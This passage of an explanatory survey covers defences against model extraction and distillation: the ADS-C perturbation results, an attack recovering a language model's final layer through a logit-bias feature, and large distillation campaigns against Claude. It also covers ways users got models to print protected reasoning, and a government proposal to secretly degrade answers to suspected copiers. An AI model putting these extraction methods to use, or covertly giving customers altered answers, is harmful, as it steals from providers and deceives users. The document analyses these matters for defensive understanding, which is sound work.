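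The harm scores were almost unrelated to how close the top two classes were, with a correlation of 0.12 on CIFAR-100, so the defence could not use them to avoid altering answers where those classes were nearly tied. At strength 0.5, it changed the top class in 26% of that victim's answers. Each such change can turn a correct answer into an error for the customer, but it harms the copy much less because it only swaps two nearly tied classes. Of the 5.9 points the copy lost, 3.1 came from changed top classes, which also reduced the victim's accuracy, and 2.8 came from distortions that left the top class unchanged and so did not affect the victim's accuracy.

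### A limit for each picture

The repair is to keep the second kind of distortion and prevent the first. For each rival class $j$, let $d_j$ be the gap between the top class's log-probability and the rival's, and let $c_j$ be the rival's harm score minus the top class's. The rival overtakes when the strength reaches $d_j/c_j$. ADS-C therefore uses the strength

$$\lambda(x)=\min\Big(\lambda,\;\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{d_j-m}{c_j}\Big)$$

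for picture $x$, or zero if this is negative. The small reserve $m$, set to 0.05, keeps the top class just ahead. In the example, the limit for the second cat picture is $(1.95-0.05)/4\approx 0.47$, and the service returns cat 0.447, fox 0.128, dog 0.425. The top class never changes, whatever the input, so the victim's accuracy stays exactly the same.

The defender can now raise the overall strength far beyond the point where the unmodified method ruins the victim model's accuracy. Ullah and Khojasteh raised it to $\lambda=3$. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, and its last column shows how much accuracy the victim would have lost for the same effect without the limit.

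| Victim | Copy, no defence | Copy, ADS-C | Copy, labels only | Cost to victim without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% | 27.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% | 32.9 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.84% | 34.51% | not tested | 22.2 points |

The copies lost 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10, while the victims lost nothing. But these copies were trained on the probabilities. An attacker who keeps only the top class gets the same labels as from an undefended service. That attacker's copy scores a third of a point lower than a copy of the undefended service on CIFAR-100, and no lower on CIFAR-10 (fourth column).

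Ullah and Khojasteh describe their aim as removing the advantage of soft labels, and argue that their defence goes further by making the probabilities worse training material than the labels. It does, but the advantage was tiny to begin with, because such overconfident victims return probabilities that hardly differ from labels. The advantage was larger when the CIFAR-100 victim returned softened probabilities with no defence, which raised the copy's accuracy by 4.7 points. Even then, returning only labels would have denied the attacker the same advantage.

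Unlike a service that returns only labels, ADS-C gives customers a list of probabilities, but at full strength the list is of little use. The first cat picture has a limit of about 1.94, at which the service reports cat 0.51 and dog 0.49, although the victim model classified the picture with 99.9% confidence. Customers who send doubtful cases to a person for checking would send nearly everything.

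Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, since the same picture always gets the same answer. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test attacks such as D-DAE, which learn to reconstruct the original probabilities, and left them to future work.

Ullah and Khojasteh also allowed some wrong labels by lifting the limit for a random tenth of the images. On CIFAR-100, the victim's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the label-only copy's fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the victim lost nearly as much as the copy, 7.9 points compared with about 8.5.

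## 2024–2026: What AI companies restrict in practice

Companies that sell language models have mostly relied on removing features, hiding text and closing accounts, which are simpler measures than the ones researchers test. In an early case, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used ordinary paid access to recover the weights of one layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models.

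The layer was the last one, which turns the model's internal state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, into a score for each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h .$$

$K$ is in the tens of thousands and $d$ is much smaller, so the scores can't vary freely. In a toy model with a two-number state and three tokens, the scores might be $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$. The third score equals the sum of the first two for every prompt, so the attacker can infer that the state has only two numbers. For a real model, the attacker collects more than $d$ complete lists of scores and calculates how many are independent, which gives $d$. The same lists also give $W$, apart from a choice of coordinates. Since $Wh=(WA)(A^{-1}h)$ for any invertible matrix $A$, the attacker can't distinguish $W$ from $WA$ using the model's answers.

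OpenAI's service reported probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to any token's score to steer what the model wrote. An attacker could use the bonus to lift any token into the reported group and then work out its original score. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix of each small model for less than $20, and found that the models' internal states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that extracting the matrix of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

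OpenAI responded by stopping the bonus from affecting the probabilities it reports. Customers can still use either feature alone, so few honest ones lost anything, and nobody receives a false answer. But the attack had only produced one layer of the model, and no change to the reported probabilities prevents someone from training a working copy on the model's text.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's language model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

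| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

This averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a single developer with a coding agent could easily send. One proxy network, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. PRADA, B4B and the puzzle defence all keep a separate tally for each account, so each tally would have covered only a small fraction of a campaign.

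The queries also looked familiar, because they covered coding, data analysis and tool use, which customers pay for. One typical prompt asked for data analysis with complete reasoning, and Anthropic concedes that it may seem harmless on its own. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts, stood out. Investigators also found shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and matching network addresses. Karchmer's theorem concerns defences that analyse queries, so it doesn't rule out detection from payment records.

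Such evidence takes time to accumulate. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax still obtained 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The proxy network also replaces accounts that Anthropic closes.

In the Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 to 4 billion. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens at the stage where developers would use such text. Lambert calls quantity a crude measure, because training on a stronger model's text sometimes makes the model being trained worse.

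### Hiding the reasoning

By the time of these campaigns, the large companies had already stopped showing full reasoning traces. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its whole trace, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI and Google also show summaries. Many newer Claude models show no reasoning by default, though customers can turn the summary on. Anthropic charges the same for the reasoning either way.

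The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry association's brief, treats the copying of reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of the threat. Companies have tried to measure how much hidden reasoning traces help someone copy a model. 许超 (Xu Chao), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an experiment that Anthropic described in October 2026. A copy trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A copy trained on summaries instead solved 71.8%.

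The copy scored 8.6 points higher when trained on full traces than when trained on summaries. How much the summaries helped depends on the copy's score before training. If it began at 60%, for instance, the summaries and answers supplied 11.8 of the 20.4 points that an attacker with full traces would have gained, so hiding the traces prevented less than half of the gain. If it began at 70%, hiding them prevented 8.6 of the 10.4 points.

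*CoT-Proxy*, a November 2026 study by Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), does include a starting point. They trained copies on a victim's actions, such as the commands it issues, and left the space for reasoning empty. A second term in the training loss penalised each copy for drifting from its original behaviour on text it had written itself. When later allowed to reason, the copies did so in their own style but acted like the victim. The study also tested adding short summaries of the victim's reasoning. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps.

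| Victim | Copy | Test | Before | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 12% | 25% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | – | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | – | 28% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed OpenAI model, and its interface returns these summaries to any customer. A copy that solves 28% of the software problems is far from a frontier model, but it has only 4 billion parameters and started near zero. In the first row, the actions added 11 points and the summaries added another 17. A provider that hides the trace but sells the summary therefore still gives copiers much of what they need.

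### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Hidden reasoning also leaked. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a customer's program sends the whole conversation back each time. This includes the model's reasoning, in an encrypted block that the customer can't read but the model can. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that a user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside such a block by editing the conversation that came before it.

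OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a similar operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

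Both companies responded by tying the reasoning to its conversation. Anthropic's service now checks that a block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the developer gets an error or can choose to continue without the reasoning. The check applies to every account on the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several others. On some models, including those two, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so a copier whose account Anthropic has closed can't continue the harvested conversations from a new account.

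Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to replace old messages with a summary and save money during a long coding task, or to add a tool halfway through. On the affected models, Anthropic advises developers to use its own features for these jobs. Those who drop the reasoning instead may pay for many more output tokens, because the model has to work things out again. Removing a password from the history is harder, because Anthropic's documentation tells developers to remove every reasoning block after the password first appears, and Claude then continues without that reasoning. People who use Anthropic's own products don't have to change anything.

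Anthropic's second measure is a classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, by Anthropic's own account. With the 1% of malicious queries and the 95% catch rate assumed earlier for SAME, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be right about

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.001\times 0.99}\approx 91\%$$

of the time when it flagged a query, compared with 2% for SAME. Anthropic's classifier has an easier job, however, because it looks for a specific act that ordinary customers seldom attempt. A copier who asks for working code and trains on the code gives it nothing to find.

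Accounts that keep trying now also face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with false-positive rates below 0.1%. An attacker can avoid the limits by opening more accounts, but still pays for blocked requests from every account. Honest customers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake. A customer whose agent sends 1,000 requests a day could pay for up to one wrongly blocked request a day, if the errors are spread evenly.

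According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's service automatically drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools for reasoning.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects to the whole approach. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions, ideally before it deletes something. He grants that reasoning traces aren't always reliable. A summary preserves some of this warning, but customers can't check what it left out. This problem began before the restrictions of 2026, when companies started showing summaries instead of full traces. The new rules mainly burden developers whose programs rewrite conversations.

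### What the companies' figures measure

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new measures had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, specifies that this reduction is measured in reasoning tokens.

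The next month, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented results from the company's own attack tests. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against its successor GPT-6.2 Astra.

This large reduction matters because copiers need text in bulk. A million attempts to extract earlier reasoning would once have produced 540,000 successes and would now produce 2,000. But the rates are averages over in-house tests, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) points out, and an attacker can use a method that works better than average. If the test used a hundred methods equally often and 99 of them never worked, the remaining one could succeed 20% of the time. A company's own tests also can't include methods it hasn't thought of.

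Anthropic's figure comes from real traffic, so it is more informative about actual attackers, but it includes only the extraction that Anthropic detects. If a copier learned to avoid detection, the figure would appear to improve.

Both companies measure how much protected text gets out, not how good the rivals' next models are. The Frontier Model Forum says that the number of outputs an attacker obtains partly determines what the copy can do, so less text should mean a weaker copy, but not in proportion. If a copier had been collecting 200 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90% reduction would leave 20 billion, as much as the Olmo 3 dataset in Lambert's comparison. A 99% reduction would leave 2 billion, which might still be useful if the copier chose the problems well. The *CoT-Proxy* results suggest that a copier could also train on visible actions and summaries instead.

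OpenAI also trained some copies on exact traces and others on summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks. The copies trained on exact traces performed better, even after some reinforcement learning. This supports hiding the exact traces, but it doesn't measure how far behind a rival would fall without them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its defences could fail if distillers switch to a less protected model, and it urges other companies to adopt similar ones. According to 许, Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and has turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. Anthropic describes this as a meaningful loss of revenue, which a company that did nothing would have avoided.

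### Official advice to alter answers

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have recommended that American developers go further and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the advice applies to requests a provider judges malicious with high confidence, and that the provider would not tell the user their response had been altered.

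This proposal is much more aggressive than the White House memo of April 2026, which promised to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate. A Lawfare commentary had found those commitments underwhelming.

Providers have sensible reasons to alter answers instead of refusing requests. A copier who is refused learns that the provider has noticed, and the agencies say that the companies' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A slightly wrong answer might go into the training data unnoticed. The provider can also distort answers heavily, because they aren't supposed to reach honest customers. Antidistillation sampling couldn't do this, because Savani and colleagues designed it for every customer's answers.

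The main objection to the defence the agencies recommend is that, by their own account, the copiers already expect it. Their advisory lists "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" among the copiers' methods. Libon and colleagues had already found that cleaning the collected traces recovers much of a copy's lost accuracy. These copiers also reach the same model through its own interface, cloud platforms and resellers, so they could compare answers to the same question and discard the ones that disagree. That would take extra queries and be less useful for open-ended work, where two good answers may differ.

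The other objection is that a provider might alter answers to legitimate customers by mistake. Altering only the answers to suspicious queries relies on the same assumption as Adaptive Misinformation, that the provider can tell who is copying. If a provider altered every answer to a proxy network like the one Anthropic found, some of the false answers would go to ordinary customers who had only bought cheap access. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists lawful uses of distillation, including tools that OpenAI offers to business customers and the development of Olmo 3. Like copying, authorised work of this kind may involve huge numbers of similar prompts. Developers can complain if they are blocked by mistake, but if they are given subtly faulty code instead, they may put it into a product.

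The government's own identifications are also open to question. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it supposedly copied in that time include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 itself was released in January. The overall accusation may still be right, since Anthropic made a similar one based on its own records, but a provider would need better evidence before corrupting a customer's answers.

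No major provider appears to have said publicly that it alters its models' outputs to hinder copying. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but the measures it described in October restrict access to reasoning. The closest thing to altered output is a feature described in *Security Deep Dive*, an analysis of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If the analysis is correct, the service can replace the text Claude writes between tool uses with a shorter summary, then restore the original for the model on the next turn. This withholds detail from a copier but doesn't introduce errors. If a provider secretly introduced errors, a customer whose program failed would find it very hard to tell them from the model's ordinary mistakes.
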